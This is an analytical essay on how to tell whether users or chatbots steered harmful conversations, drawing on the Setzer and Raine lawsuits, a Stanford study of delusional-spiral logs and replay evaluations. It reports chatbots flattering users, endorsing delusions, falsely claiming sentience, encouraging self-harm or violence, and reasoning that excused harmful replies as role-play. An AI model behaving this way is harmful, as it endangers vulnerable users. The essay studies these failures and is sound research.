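Neither study had a user rewrite a chatbot's reply. In the work by Geng and colleagues, the models wrote their own side of every debate. In the Nicholls experiment, Lee's messages became more disturbed as the chatbot's replies became more extreme, so either could have changed how the models responded. The replies also sounded like a chatbot's because a chatbot wrote them, whereas a sentence inserted by a teenager might stand out. The models received dozens of consistent turns, while a user may rewrite only a single line.

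A direct test would keep all the user's messages the same, change one chatbot reply, and generate many continuations from each version. A third version could leave the chatbot's reply alone and put the same sentence in the user's message. If "She's punishing you" led to more accusations when marked as the chatbot's words than when marked as Jo's, the difference would measure how much the model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. Until someone runs that test, it is reasonable to believe that rewritten replies influence later ones, but the size of the typical effect is unknown.

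### What Character.AI said about Sewell Setzer's chats

Setzer downloaded Character.AI, an app where users write the characters, in April 2023, soon after he turned 14. He spent months in a romantic and sexual exchange with "Dany", a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October.

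In CBS News' *Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*, Jerry Ruoti, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, said that in "a number of instances" the user had rewritten the character's responses to make them explicit. He added that "the most sexually graphic responses were not originated by the Character".

If this is true, someone who quoted those replies as examples of what the model would write to a child would be quoting the child. But the claim covers only the most graphic sexual replies and an unstated number of other sexual ones. The model could still have written milder sexual replies, as well as suggestive lines that Setzer then made explicit. In a correspondence of that length, "a number of instances" could mean ordinary use of the edit button or a sustained effort to change the character. The statement quoted by CBS News omits the count, dates and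 original wording that an outsider would need to check it.

The order of events also matters. Barron (2025), in *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*, describes an early chat in which a different character, a teacher, turned the conversation towards sexual role-play. If nobody edited that reply, the model introduced a sexual theme to a 14-year-old in one of his first conversations on the app. The article first ran in The New York Times Magazine, and an organisation connected to the family's legal team has reposted it. It doesn't mention the editing claim, so it can't settle who wrote the line.

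### What the claim leaves out

Ruoti's statement doesn't address the chats about suicide. In their last exchange, as Barron reports it, the character asked Setzer to come home to her as soon as possible. He asked what would happen if he came home right now, and it replied, "Please do, my sweet king." Garcia quoted nearly the same words to CBS News. The exchange isn't sexually graphic, and Ruoti did not say that Setzer had written the character's part.

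The complaint also includes screenshots of an earlier conversation. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, the chatbot asked Setzer whether he had been considering suicide, then appeared to normalise or even encourage it after he described a fear about dying. The company's statement does not address these lines either.

Barron's account suggests how each side may have contributed. The character tried to dissuade Setzer when he used words such as "suicide", but urged him to hurry when he wrote about coming home to her. Barron says that Setzer began using that phrase in late 2023, which would mean that he introduced it and the model added the urgency. The phrase probably meant different things in the story and in his life. Garcia told CBS News that Setzer thought he could enter the character's world by dying, while for a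 model continuing a romance, a reunion would be an obvious next scene.

Former Google employees told Barron that the team behind an earlier chatbot, Meena, had found it easy to get suitable replies to explicit statements about suicide but hard to get them when users spoke indirectly. Two of Meena's lead engineers later founded Character.AI, and the head of Meena's safety work joined them. This history makes indirect language a foreseeable problem for Character.AI, though it doesn't prove what the company knew about its own product in 2024.

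The rewritten sexual replies might have affected the final exchange indirectly, since a model is more likely to express devotion when its context is already full of it, including devotion typed by the user. But a rewritten line can affect a reply directly only while it remains in the context. Nicholls and colleagues note that the original ChatGPT could process only about 3,000 words at a time. If Character.AI's model had a similar limit, an edit from the previous autumn would have dropped out long before February, though it could have shaped the replies that followed it, and those could have shaped later ones. To settle this, we would need to know the dates of the edits and the length of context the app used at the time.

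### The family's case and the court

Garcia's complaint is largely about the product and the company's choices. In a passage quoted in The Nightly's *Lawsuit claims Character.AI is responsible for teen’s suicide*, she argues that Character.AI knew, or should have known, that children like Setzer would receive sexually explicit material. Her lawyers' summary, Social Media Victims Law Center's *Mom Sues AI Chatbot Character.AI in Federal Lawsuit After Sons Death*, adds that the company gave teenagers unrestricted access to lifelike companions without proper safeguards.

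The company's claim that Setzer edited the character's replies weakens the complaint's allegation that he was "subjected to" sexualised encounters, because that phrase fits poorly with sentences he wrote himself. The claim does little against the rest of the complaint. By the company's own account, the app let a 14-year-old put explicit text into a character's replies and continue the conversation from there. A safer design could have refused the edit or refused to continue after it.

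In court, Character.AI's lawyers relied on another argument, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. As Barron explains, this defence required the court to find only that the words were speech, not to identify a speaker. The company could therefore have won on that ground without anyone establishing which replies Setzer had rewritten.

The judge had set a trial for November 2026, but the parties agreed to settle in January. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* reports that the companies also agreed to settle related cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. Neither JURIST nor Barron mentions a ruling on the editing claim, so apparently no court tested it, and without a trial the edit history was never examined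 in public. The claim remains one company official's statement to the press, neither confirmed nor refuted.

### The "edited" label and the Texas case

The families in the Texas case seem to have anticipated the same defence. They sued in December 2024 on behalf of two children, including a 17-year-old who had complained to a chatbot about limits on his screen time. The chatbot allegedly replied that it wasn't surprised when children killed their parents after years of abuse. Character.AI labels a reply "edited" if a user has changed it, and the families' lawyers said that none of the chat logs cited in the suit had been edited, Michigan Public reported. The company declined to comment on the litigation.

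That is the lawyers' claim, but they would have taken a risk by making it up, because the company could easily have checked it against its own records. If it is accurate, the remark about killing parents is the model's unedited text, though the teenager could still have regenerated replies until it appeared.

The label shows that someone changed a reply but not what they changed, so a corrected comma and an invented threat would get the same label. A reader needs the original text to tell which it was. Later replies that build on the changed line have no label. A screenshot can also crop the label out, and copied text may lose it.

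### What teenagers could still edit

Character.AI limited teenagers' ability to edit the chatbot's replies in December 2024, within weeks of telling CBS News that Setzer had rewritten replies. TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* describes this limit, along with a separate model for under-18s and better filters on what they typed. The company said the teenagers' model was meant to make users less likely to encounter sensitive content or prompt the model for it, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*. The company evidently treated user-written replies as a way around its filters. That is consistent with Ruoti's statement, but it doesn't confirm what happened in Setzer's chats.

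In October 2025 the company went further, announcing that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit their chat time until then (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots*, 2025). A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) objected that the change kept the features that make people emotionally dependent, which also affect adults.

In a teenager's transcript from the app dated before December 2024, the user could have written any of the chatbot's replies, so the "edited" label or the company's records are the first things to check. From then until November 2025, a rewritten reply is less likely, though a teenager who had given a false age may have kept the adult controls. If an open-ended chat took place later, it would be unclear how the teenager got access at all.

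## What published transcripts leave out

Without a trial, nobody outside Character.AI could check how many of the chatbot's lines Sewell Setzer had rewritten. Outsiders usually can't check this in other cases either. They see a screenshot, a link, a few lines from a lawsuit or a percentage from a study of chat logs, and each leaves out something they need to judge who steered the conversation. Someone also chose which conversation to publish and which part of it to include.

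### What each kind of record keeps

For ChatGPT, the main kinds of record compare as follows. "Not listed" means that OpenAI's help pages don't mention the item among the contents.

| Record | Custom instructions | Memory | Discarded replies | Edits | Timestamps | Model version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Only with a picture of the settings | Only with a picture of the settings | No | Only if the app labels them | If on screen | If on screen |
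| Shared link | No | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Account export | Yes | Not listed | Yes, as branches | Yes, as branches | Yes | Yes |
| Donated log | If the donor sends the export | Not listed | If the donor sends the export | If the donor sends the export | If the donor sends the export | If the donor sends the export |
| Court exhibit | If a party files them | If a party files it | If a party files them | If a party files them | If a party files them | If a party files it |

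A shared link is harder to fake than a screenshot because OpenAI hosts the page. But according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account is a snapshot that omits anything the user wrote afterwards, and it can contain a single reply. Shared links also leave out custom instructions, so a stranger reading Jo's chat wouldn't know that she had saved "Never contradict me".

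Links are also anonymous by default, and they stop working when the user deletes the conversation or the account. A newspaper that gathers thousands of links can learn how ChatGPT answers many people, but usually not what any of them had discussed with it the day before. A complete transcript from one user can show a belief growing over weeks, but not how often that happens to other users.

The account export is much fuller and keeps abandoned branches. In an appendix, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* describes ChatGPT's export file as a tree that includes regenerated replies and edited messages. The file also contains the parts of the context that were hidden from the user. This description is based on exports that the Stanford researchers received by early 2026. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, updated in December 2026, doesn't mention branches,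 so anyone relying on a newer export should check that it still includes them.

They should also check how their software reads the file. In *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user posted code that starts from the latest message and works back to the first, so it recovers one path and skips every other branch. The only system messages it keeps are those marked as the user's own, which are probably the custom instructions.

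Another forum user said that after they edited an early message on a phone, more than 300 later messages disappeared from view (*Conversation rewound after editing a prompt*). Search still found them, and ChatGPT still had the memories it had saved from them. A screenshot taken that day would have shown a short conversation, even though the hidden messages could still have shaped other chats through memory.

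Families may struggle to get an export. OpenAI asks for access to the email inbox or phone number linked to the account, and the download link for an export requested in the settings expires after 24 hours. People with business accounts can't request one for themselves. A parent who doesn't have the phone or the password may have to depend on the company or a court.

### How missing tries weaken the evidence

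Suppose a circulating screenshot shows a chatbot telling a user, "Your sister is plotting against you." The app could be running on either of two models. In this context, model A gives such a reply 1 per cent of the time and model B 20 per cent of the time.

If the user accepted the first reply, the screenshot is 20 times as likely if B is true as if A is true. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. Someone who began by thinking A and B equally likely should now be about 95 per cent sure of B.

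But suppose the user would have regenerated the reply up to 30 times to get the accusation. A would then have produced it 26 per cent of the time, by the formula for repeated tries, and B almost always. B is now only about 3.8 times as likely as A to produce the screenshot, so the same reader should be 79 per cent sure that it was B.

| What the reader knows | Chance with model A | Chance with model B | Evidence favours |
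|---|---|---|---|
| The accusation came on a single try | 1% | 20% | B by 20 to 1 |
| It came within 5 tries | 4.9% | 67% | B by 14 to 1 |
| It came within 30 tries | 26% | 99.9% | B by 3.8 to 1 |
| It came within 100 tries | 63% | Almost 100% | B by 1.6 to 1 |
| It came on exactly the 30th try | 0.75% | 0.03% | A by 24 to 1 |

The last row shows why discarded replies are worth keeping. If an export contains 29 harmless replies followed by the accusation, the evidence points to A, because B would rarely produce that many replies without accusing anyone. The evidence switches from B to A at the sixteenth try. A reader who has only the kept reply can't tell which try produced it, so the same screenshot could support either model.

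The same problem arises when the user never regenerates but somebody else picks the worst line from a long log. If each model's chance of making such an accusation in a given reply stays constant over 200 replies, A has an 87 per cent chance of making at least one and B is almost certain to. The quoted line then favours B by about 1.15 to 1, which is almost no evidence about which model wrote it, though it still proves that the product could write it.

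### From all conversations to one excerpt

Several filters determine how much of a conversation the public reads, and the first is whether the user deleted it. People may delete chats that embarrass or frighten them, and OpenAI warns that an export can't restore a deleted chat. Since a frightening chat may be one in which the chatbot behaved badly, deletion probably hides a good deal of model-led harm. It could also hide the user's role if someone preparing a complaint deleted the chats in which they had pushed for the replies.

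Some evidence never reaches the user. Fortune (2025) reported that the family's figures in the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death include 377 messages that OpenAI's systems flagged for self-harm. He couldn't see those flags in the conversation. A chatbot's ordinary-sounding reply looks worse once a reader knows the company's software had detected danger, so leaving out company-held records tends to protect the company.

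Next, somebody has to notice the harm. People who still believe that a chatbot helped them discover new physics see no harm to report, so the most persuasive conversations may be missing from collections of harmful ones. Conversations may also be missing if they belonged to isolated people whose phones nobody examined after their deaths. These collections also leave out uneventful conversations, which are far more numerous, so they can't show how often chatbots cause harm.

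People who come forward may differ from those who don't. Suppose chatbots lead half of all delusional spirals and users lead the other half. If 3 per cent of people in chatbot-led spirals send their logs to researchers, but only 1 per cent of people in user-led spirals do, chatbots will appear to have led three-quarters of them. This pattern is plausible because people who feel deceived have a grievance, and those who remember demanding the replies may prefer to forget them. But the people a chatbot misled most may also be the slowest to recover, which would lower the share of spirals that chatbots appear to have led.

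Users can also choose which chats to donate, and sexual conversations are the obvious ones to withhold. Leaving them out would hide both unwanted advances by companion chatbots and explicit text that users wrote themselves. If the user has died, relatives decide what to release, and they may want to protect the person's memory.

Finally, whoever publishes a transcript chooses which parts to quote. A family's lawyers have an incentive to quote the chatbot's worst replies, while a company's lawyers have an incentive to quote its best. Journalists want memorable lines, which tends to make both the user and the chatbot seem stranger than they usually were. Responsible newspapers also rightly leave out details of suicide methods, but this removes some of the most dangerous things a chatbot can write, so a careful article may make the model look safer than the full transcript would.

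These filters push in different directions, and without knowing their strength a reader can't assume that they cancel out.

### The Stanford study of nineteen users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* gives the fullest picture of such conversations so far, and several of these filters affected its data. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from nineteen people. From September 2025 to January 2026, they ran a survey for people who felt that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically, advertised by public announcement and word of mouth. More logs came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their cases, and the journalists' reporting supported the logs. Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI, helped find participants, and OpenAI contributed a gift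 and computing credits.

The researchers excluded logs that were not in English, that they could not easily process or that showed no sign of delusions. All nineteen logs therefore show delusional thinking because the researchers selected for it. The study can describe what happened in bad cases, but without a comparison group it cannot show how common they are or how they differ from ordinary ones. Only four participants gave their age and sex, and the researchers had no diagnoses.

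The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drafted 53 labels for sorting the messages, then later cut them to 28. Some labels apply to the user, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others to the chatbot, such as claiming to be sentient. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, scored every message from 0 to 10 on each relevant label. A score of 7 was usually enough to apply the label, but most labels about harm required a 9.

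Human raters then checked 560 of these decisions, three raters to each. The model agreed with their majority 77.9 per cent of the time. Its mistakes went mostly in one direction. It missed only 8 of the 191 cases that the raters identified, but they upheld only 183 of the 299 labels it had applied. Some labels did much better than others:

| Label | Average share of messages | Labels the human raters upheld |
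|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or chat grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot restates what the user wrote | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
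| Chatbot encourages or enables violence | 0.1% | 3 of 10 |

The figures for romance and sentience look fairly solid, but the one for grand significance doesn't. If raters upheld the same proportion of the model's labels throughout the logs, the true share would be nearer 12 per cent than 37.5, though thirteen messages are too few to be sure. The raters never all agreed that a message in the sample deserved that label, so the problem may lie as much in the concept as in the model.

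The percentages are averages of the nineteen users' own rates, so someone with 125 messages counts as much as someone with 121,415. Two people supplied 48 per cent of all the messages, and averaging this way stops the heaviest users from dominating the results. A percentage for "chatbot messages" is therefore not the share of all the chatbot messages in the collection.

The headline finding is that chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 per cent of their messages, according to the chart and the researchers' summary, though the paper's introduction gives more than 80 per cent. The category is broad. It includes any positive affirmation and restating what the user wrote, which a good listener also does, so much of it could be ordinary politeness. Chatbots endorsed delusions in about 29 per cent of their messages, which is a lower but more worrying figure.

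After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued for more than twice as long on average as after other messages at a similar point. Claims of sentience by the chatbot were associated with conversations more than 50 per cent longer. The researchers describe these as correlations. Affection could keep people talking, or people who were already attached could both talk longer and be more affectionate.

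They also found that a chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so as it was in general. The chatbot may have been encouraging the user. But the comparison is with the whole collection, including chats about work and physics, and when a user is engaged in a love story, both sides will naturally express affection. If some users regenerated cold replies until they got a warm one, their choices would also have helped raise the figure.

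The study can't separate that effect because the researchers kept only one branch of each conversation. If the export marked a current message, they kept the path from the start to that message. Otherwise, they kept the longest path. This excluded replies that users had rejected. It would also have excluded 300 messages if someone had edited an early message, as the forum user did, and the export had marked the new branch as current. The researchers also removed the hidden messages, and the published methods describe no analysis of custom instructions. Some of the chatbots' behaviour could therefore have come from saved instructions that the labelling model never received.

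The researchers should be able to fill these gaps. Ten of the nineteen participants, who account for about 90 per cent of the messages, supplied ChatGPT's structured export files. The researchers could use these files to count how often each person regenerated a reply, and to compare the replies that person kept with those they rejected. The other nine participants sent HTML, PDF or Word files, which are less useful for this. PDFs, for instance, have no message timestamps.

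The numbers on crises are smaller and need more care. Two researchers checked every user message that the model had labelled suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2 per cent of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent, and encouraged or enabled self-harm in 9.9 per cent. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

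The chart shows the chatbot encouraging violence in response to 33.3 per cent of violent messages and discouraging it in response to 16.7 per cent. The paper's text gives 17 per cent for encouragement, but this is probably a mistake, since the introduction and the researchers' summary both match the chart. The 33.3 per cent figure is also uncertain, because the researchers checked all the users' violent messages by hand but not the chatbot's replies, and raters had upheld only three of ten labels for encouraging violence. Only two of the nineteen participants had five or more violent messages, and only three had five or more suicidal ones, so the percentages mostly describe a few people's conversations.

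The paper also reports in one place that all nineteen users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that fifteen did. Both figures can be right, because the fifteen in the full table are users who sent at least five such messages. The other four may have sent fewer.

The logs still matter. In one, a user who believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend said he intended to kill people there. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted to, take revenge with her beside him. It is hard to think of a custom instruction that would make that reply acceptable. But the study can't establish how often chatbots write such things unprompted, or who escalated these nineteen conversations.

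### What each side quotes in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents filed their complaint on 26 August 2025 (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They claim that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. They quote from his chats and also rely on counts of how often suicide was mentioned. Fortune reported that Raine mentioned it 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times.

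The chatbot mentioned suicide six times for each time the teenager did, but that ratio doesn't show whether its replies were dangerous or protective. It may have been pressing the subject on him. However, chatbots usually write more than their users, and a reply that recommends a suicide hotline or refuses to discuss suicide would also count as a mention.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI, Raine told ChatGPT shortly before his death that he had repeatedly reached out to people around him. Bloomberg Law reported that the company argued a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT did not cause his death.

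The 100 referrals are as hard to interpret as the 1,275 mentions. They would be strong evidence for OpenAI if ChatGPT referred him to help every time he was in danger, but if he was in danger several hundred times, it usually failed to refer him. Dividing 100 by the 377 flagged messages gives about 27 per cent, but that is the share of flagged messages that received a referral only if each referral answered a different one, which the published figures don't establish. Referrals in January would also be weak evidence if they had stopped by April. And a reply could recommend a hotline and then continue with something harmful.

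The two counts can both be accurate, but the broader claims built on them can't. J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the Raines, told PolitiFact that ChatGPT "relentlessly validated everything that Adam said". If ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, "everything" is an exaggeration, unless it validated him in the same replies. OpenAI's suggestion that the full history clears the product is also hard to accept, because the company submitted the transcripts under seal and the public can't read them.

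OpenAI says that it limited the sensitive evidence it cited in public, and that its response supplies context missing from the complaint. Sealing a dead teenager's conversations is reasonable, given his family's privacy and the risk to other vulnerable readers, among other concerns. But it leaves the public with excerpts that the family and the company chose for opposite purposes, and no way to check them against the full conversations. Even the judge would need any saved instructions and discarded replies, as well as the visible messages, to settle who steered the conversation.

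The case is now part of the coordinated California proceeding. Lawyers filed a motion on 14 November 2025 asking for several suits to be handled together. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the motion as partisan, as such motions naturally are. Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court heard the request on 30 January 2026 and granted it. The court's *Order Re* (2026) lists the Raine and Brooks cases among those covered. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) puts the original number of cases at 12, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts it at 13. Families have since filed more.

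Murphy paused the cases until a trial judge could take them over. In November 2026, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* still reported the family's allegations and OpenAI's denial in the Raine case, but no outcome. The joint proceeding is partly meant to let the cases share discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence. That could give the families records that no user's export contains, such as how OpenAI's software scored the 377 flagged messages and what, if anything, it did next.

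## Methods for finding out who steered a conversation

Who steered a conversation depends on what would have happened if the user or the chatbot had acted differently. Even a complete export, with every branch and setting, records only what happened, so finding out takes an experiment or a good substitute for one.

### The ideal test

An experimenter could test why the chatbot first told Jo that her sister was plotting against her. They could give the original model the full context up to that point, generate 200 replies to the same message, and count how many accuse her sister. They could then change one thing, generate another 200 replies, and count again. The change could be deleting the persona or a saved instruction, rewording Jo's messages so that they assume nothing about her sister, or using another model. The difference between the two counts shows how much that one thing mattered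 at that point.

The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of replies. If 30 per cent of 200 replies contain an accusation, the margin of error is about 6 points either way. If none do, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, which is a lot for a product with millions of users. Many published tests generate only one reply to each message, which gives little evidence of how likely that reply was.

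The test is exact only for a single reply. If the chatbot had reassured Jo at message 12, she might have written something different at message 13, and we can't know what. Mehta and colleagues point out that testing this on other vulnerable people would be unethical. Researchers have instead looked for patterns in real logs, rerun real conversations one reply at a time, or had a second model play the user.

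### Four paths of influence

Much of this work starts from the idea of a feedback loop, which Dohnány and colleagues call bidirectional belief amplification. A user voices a worry, and the chatbot confirms it fluently and confidently. The user becomes more certain and expresses the worry more strongly. That stronger statement enters the context and makes the chatbot more likely to confirm the worry again. A rival account holds that chatbots only echo their users, whose delusions would have developed in much the same way without a chatbot.

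Mehta and colleagues tested these accounts on the logs of the nineteen users described in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They used a model to label each message yes or no for whether it endorsed a delusion. They then estimated how well earlier messages predict later ones along four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party to itself.

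Their statistical model keeps a running total, z, for each path. Every delusional message adds 1 to the total, which shrinks by a fixed proportion at each turn of the party under influence:

z now = e^(−λ) × (z before + new delusional messages)

A larger λ means that the influence fades faster. The totals then feed into the log-odds of a delusional message, which is the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of any other message. For the chatbot's messages, the equation is

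log-odds = α + β₁ × z(user to chatbot) + β₂ × z(chatbot to itself)

where α is a baseline and each β is the strength of a path. A matching equation predicts the user's messages. Baselines and strengths vary from user to user, while the fading rates are the same for everyone.

The next table shows how much one delusional message multiplies the odds of another, based on the average estimates and assuming no other delusional messages come between them. The last column gives the average influence along each path across the real logs, in log-odds.

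| Path | Next turn | Turn after that | Fifth turn | Half-life in turns | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | × 3.5 | × 1.3 | × 1.0 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | × 1.7 | × 1.3 | × 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | × 2.1 | × 1.8 | × 1.3 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | × 2.6 | × 2.1 | × 1.4 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

For an average user, a chatbot had about a 7 per cent chance of endorsing a delusion if no earlier message had been delusional. One delusional message from the user raised that to 21 per cent for the next reply and 9 per cent for the one after. The chatbot's own delusional messages had a smaller immediate effect, but it lasted longer, so the effects of several in a row added up. For about a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's earlier messages had multiplied the odds that the message would be delusional by more than seven. Mehta and colleagues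 conclude that users cause sharp, short rises in delusion and that chatbots sustain them.

The evidence that chatbots influence users is weaker than that summary may suggest. Summed over all later turns, one delusional message from a user raises the chatbot's log-odds of sending one by about 1.6, while one from the chatbot raises the user's by about 0.9. The average effect in the table is still higher from chatbot to user than from user to chatbot, at least partly because the chatbots sent about twice as many delusional messages. The confidence intervals for the two averages also overlap.

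Mehta and colleagues tested whether the chatbots influenced their users at all by removing the path from chatbot to user and refitting the model. The fit got worse, with a chi-square statistic of 2988.49 on 3 degrees of freedom, one each for the path's average strength, its variation between users and its fading rate. If the path had no effect, a value above about 16 would occur only once in a thousand tries.

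That is strong evidence that the chatbots' messages help predict what users write next, but they help only slightly. Across the 180,921 user messages, they raise the probability the model gave each observed label by less than 1 per cent on average. With so much data, even a small effect can be detected with near certainty. The test also covers only one of the four paths, so the finding that chatbots sustain delusions through their own earlier messages rests on the estimates in the table.

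Prediction doesn't prove causation, either. A falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it. Mehta and colleagues say that their method can't rule out unobserved causes.

### Could a persona look like self-influence?

One unobserved cause might be a persona that the user wrote. Suppose a user spends a quarter of their time in chats with an "awakened" persona and the rest in ordinary chats. The chatbot endorses a delusion in 60 per cent of its replies as the persona and 5 per cent of its other replies, and no reply affects the next. Across all the chats, the chatbot would endorse a delusion 49 per cent of the time after a reply that did so, but only 12 per cent of the time after one that did not. Its earlier replies would seem to strongly influence its later ones, although the persona accounted for the whole difference.

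The model used by Mehta and colleagues accounts for part of this. It gives each user their own baseline, which would absorb the effect of a persona present in every chat, and it resets the running totals when a new conversation starts. But it has no baseline for each conversation and no term for a persona or custom instructions. If a user switched a persona on in some chats and off in others, the difference could appear in the model's estimates as the chatbot influencing itself. The short half-life doesn't rule this out, because the last few replies are a good indication of whether a persona is active.

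Mehta and colleagues don't discuss personas as a confound, so this is an inference from their equations, and nobody has shown that it happened. A change of topic could have the same effect, as could a user regenerating replies until the chatbot agreed. The labelling may add to the problem because the labelling model was also given the preceding messages, and a delusional message could have made the next one look more delusional than it was.

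The path probably isn't just an artefact. Nicholls and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave riskier replies after they inserted a delusional history into its context, so at least some models carry on from what they appear to have said. A persona is more likely to have inflated the estimate than to have created it. Adding a baseline for each conversation would be a good check, and others should be able to try it if Mehta and colleagues release their yes-or-no labels as planned. Testing for personas directly would require the text and settings, which the team is keeping private.

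### Replaying real conversations

Replay, which means giving a recorded conversation to a model again, comes closer to the ideal test. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 stretches of conversation, each up to 20 messages long, from 18 of the same users. At every user message, they gave the tested model the stretch up to that point, including the original chatbot's replies, and generated one new reply. They scored each new reply but never added it to the conversation, which continued with the original text.

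Another model, GPT-5.1, judged the replies for 16 behaviours. The table shows three of them, each measured in windows that the researchers chose because the original chatbot had shown that behaviour.

| Source of the replies | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original transcripts | 85.4% | 81.1% | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |
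| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 56.3% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |

Every model received the same user messages and history, but their replies differed, so a company can't fairly say that any chatbot would have written the same thing. Still, all of these models misrepresented themselves as sentient in more than a tenth of their replies, so the conversations had some influence even on the safest.

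Different models can respond very differently to the same message. When a user wrote, "I told you originally I would make you feel things," GPT-5.4 Mini replied that it didn't really have feelings. GPT-5.4, a larger model from the same company, told the user that they had succeeded. Each model replied only once, so the difference could be partly luck.

Moore and colleagues also read the hidden reasoning that one Qwen model generated before replying. The reasoning often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as role-play or creative writing, even though the logs came from people who had reported real delusions. In a dispute over whether a conversation was fiction, such reasoning would be useful evidence of how the model had processed it, but not of how the user had understood it. Dohnány and colleagues also warn that written reasoning isn't a dependable guide to what happens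 inside a model.

Replay is limited as a test of steering because the tested model always inherits the original chatbot's earlier replies. The user it answers has already been encouraged by another chatbot, and the tested model might never have let the conversation get that far. Replay can show that a model is able to recover from a bad conversation, but a low score doesn't mean the model would have started one.

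### Why GPT-4o looked milder the second time

When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, it showed delusional behaviours in 50.3 per cent of turns, compared with 86.2 per cent in the original transcripts. These behaviours include endorsing delusions, mystical themes and false claims about the chatbot's abilities. Sycophancy fell from 62.2 to 35.5 per cent. Something the users did could explain the gap, but there are several other possible explanations.

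The first explanation Moore and colleagues give is that they chose the windows because they were harmful. They generally started with the tenth of windows in which a behaviour was most common, then picked those that showed it clearly. If every reply had a 50 per cent chance of delusional behaviour and each window had ten replies, 17 per cent of windows would contain seven or more delusional replies by luck alone. On average, 74 per cent of the replies in those windows would be delusional. Rerunning them would bring the rate back to 50 per cent, although nothing about the model or the users had changed. Real windows differ for reasons besides luck, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that selection alone could produce a large gap.

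They also suggest that the rerun lacked parts of the original context, such as system prompts and memories from other chats, or used a different version of GPT-4o. The windows also cut off earlier messages from the same conversation. Some of this missing material would have come from the company and some from the user, so the gap can't be attributed to either.

The comparison is also uneven, because GPT-4o wrote only about 64 per cent of the original replies in these windows. Another 26 per cent came from unknown models, 8 per cent from GPT-5 models and 2 per cent from others. But this mixture alone can't explain the gap. If the original GPT-4o replies had been delusional at the rerun's rate of 50.3 per cent, the rate for the other replies would have to be about 150 per cent, which is impossible, to bring the average up to 86.2 per cent.

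Discarded replies may also help explain the gap, though nobody has tested this. The original transcripts contain only the replies that users kept, while the rerun kept the first reply each time. Suppose users retried 20 per cent of replies once, the rate Chai Research reported for its own app, and retried only replies without delusional behaviour. That would raise the delusional share from 50 to about 60 per cent. Regeneration could therefore account for part of the gap, but explaining all of it would take much heavier selection.

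### What a longer history does

In a separate experiment, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 more of the conversation that came before each window. With 350 extra messages, it failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1 per cent of its replies to users with suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0 per cent. Not every window has that many messages before it, so part of the rise could come from a change in which conversations were included.

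They also tried to separate the effect of the history's length from that of its content. After allowing for how often the original chatbot had shown the same behaviour, every extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviours by about 4 points and relationship behaviours, such as expressing love, by about 6. Discouragement of harm fell by about 4 points. Sycophancy and active help with harm didn't clearly change.

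These figures show that a rerun based on a short excerpt can make a model look safer than it was in the full conversation. They don't show whose messages caused the harm, because a longer history contains more from both the user and the chatbot, and the analysis controlled for the chatbot's earlier behaviour but not for what the user had written.

### Testing the app and the model

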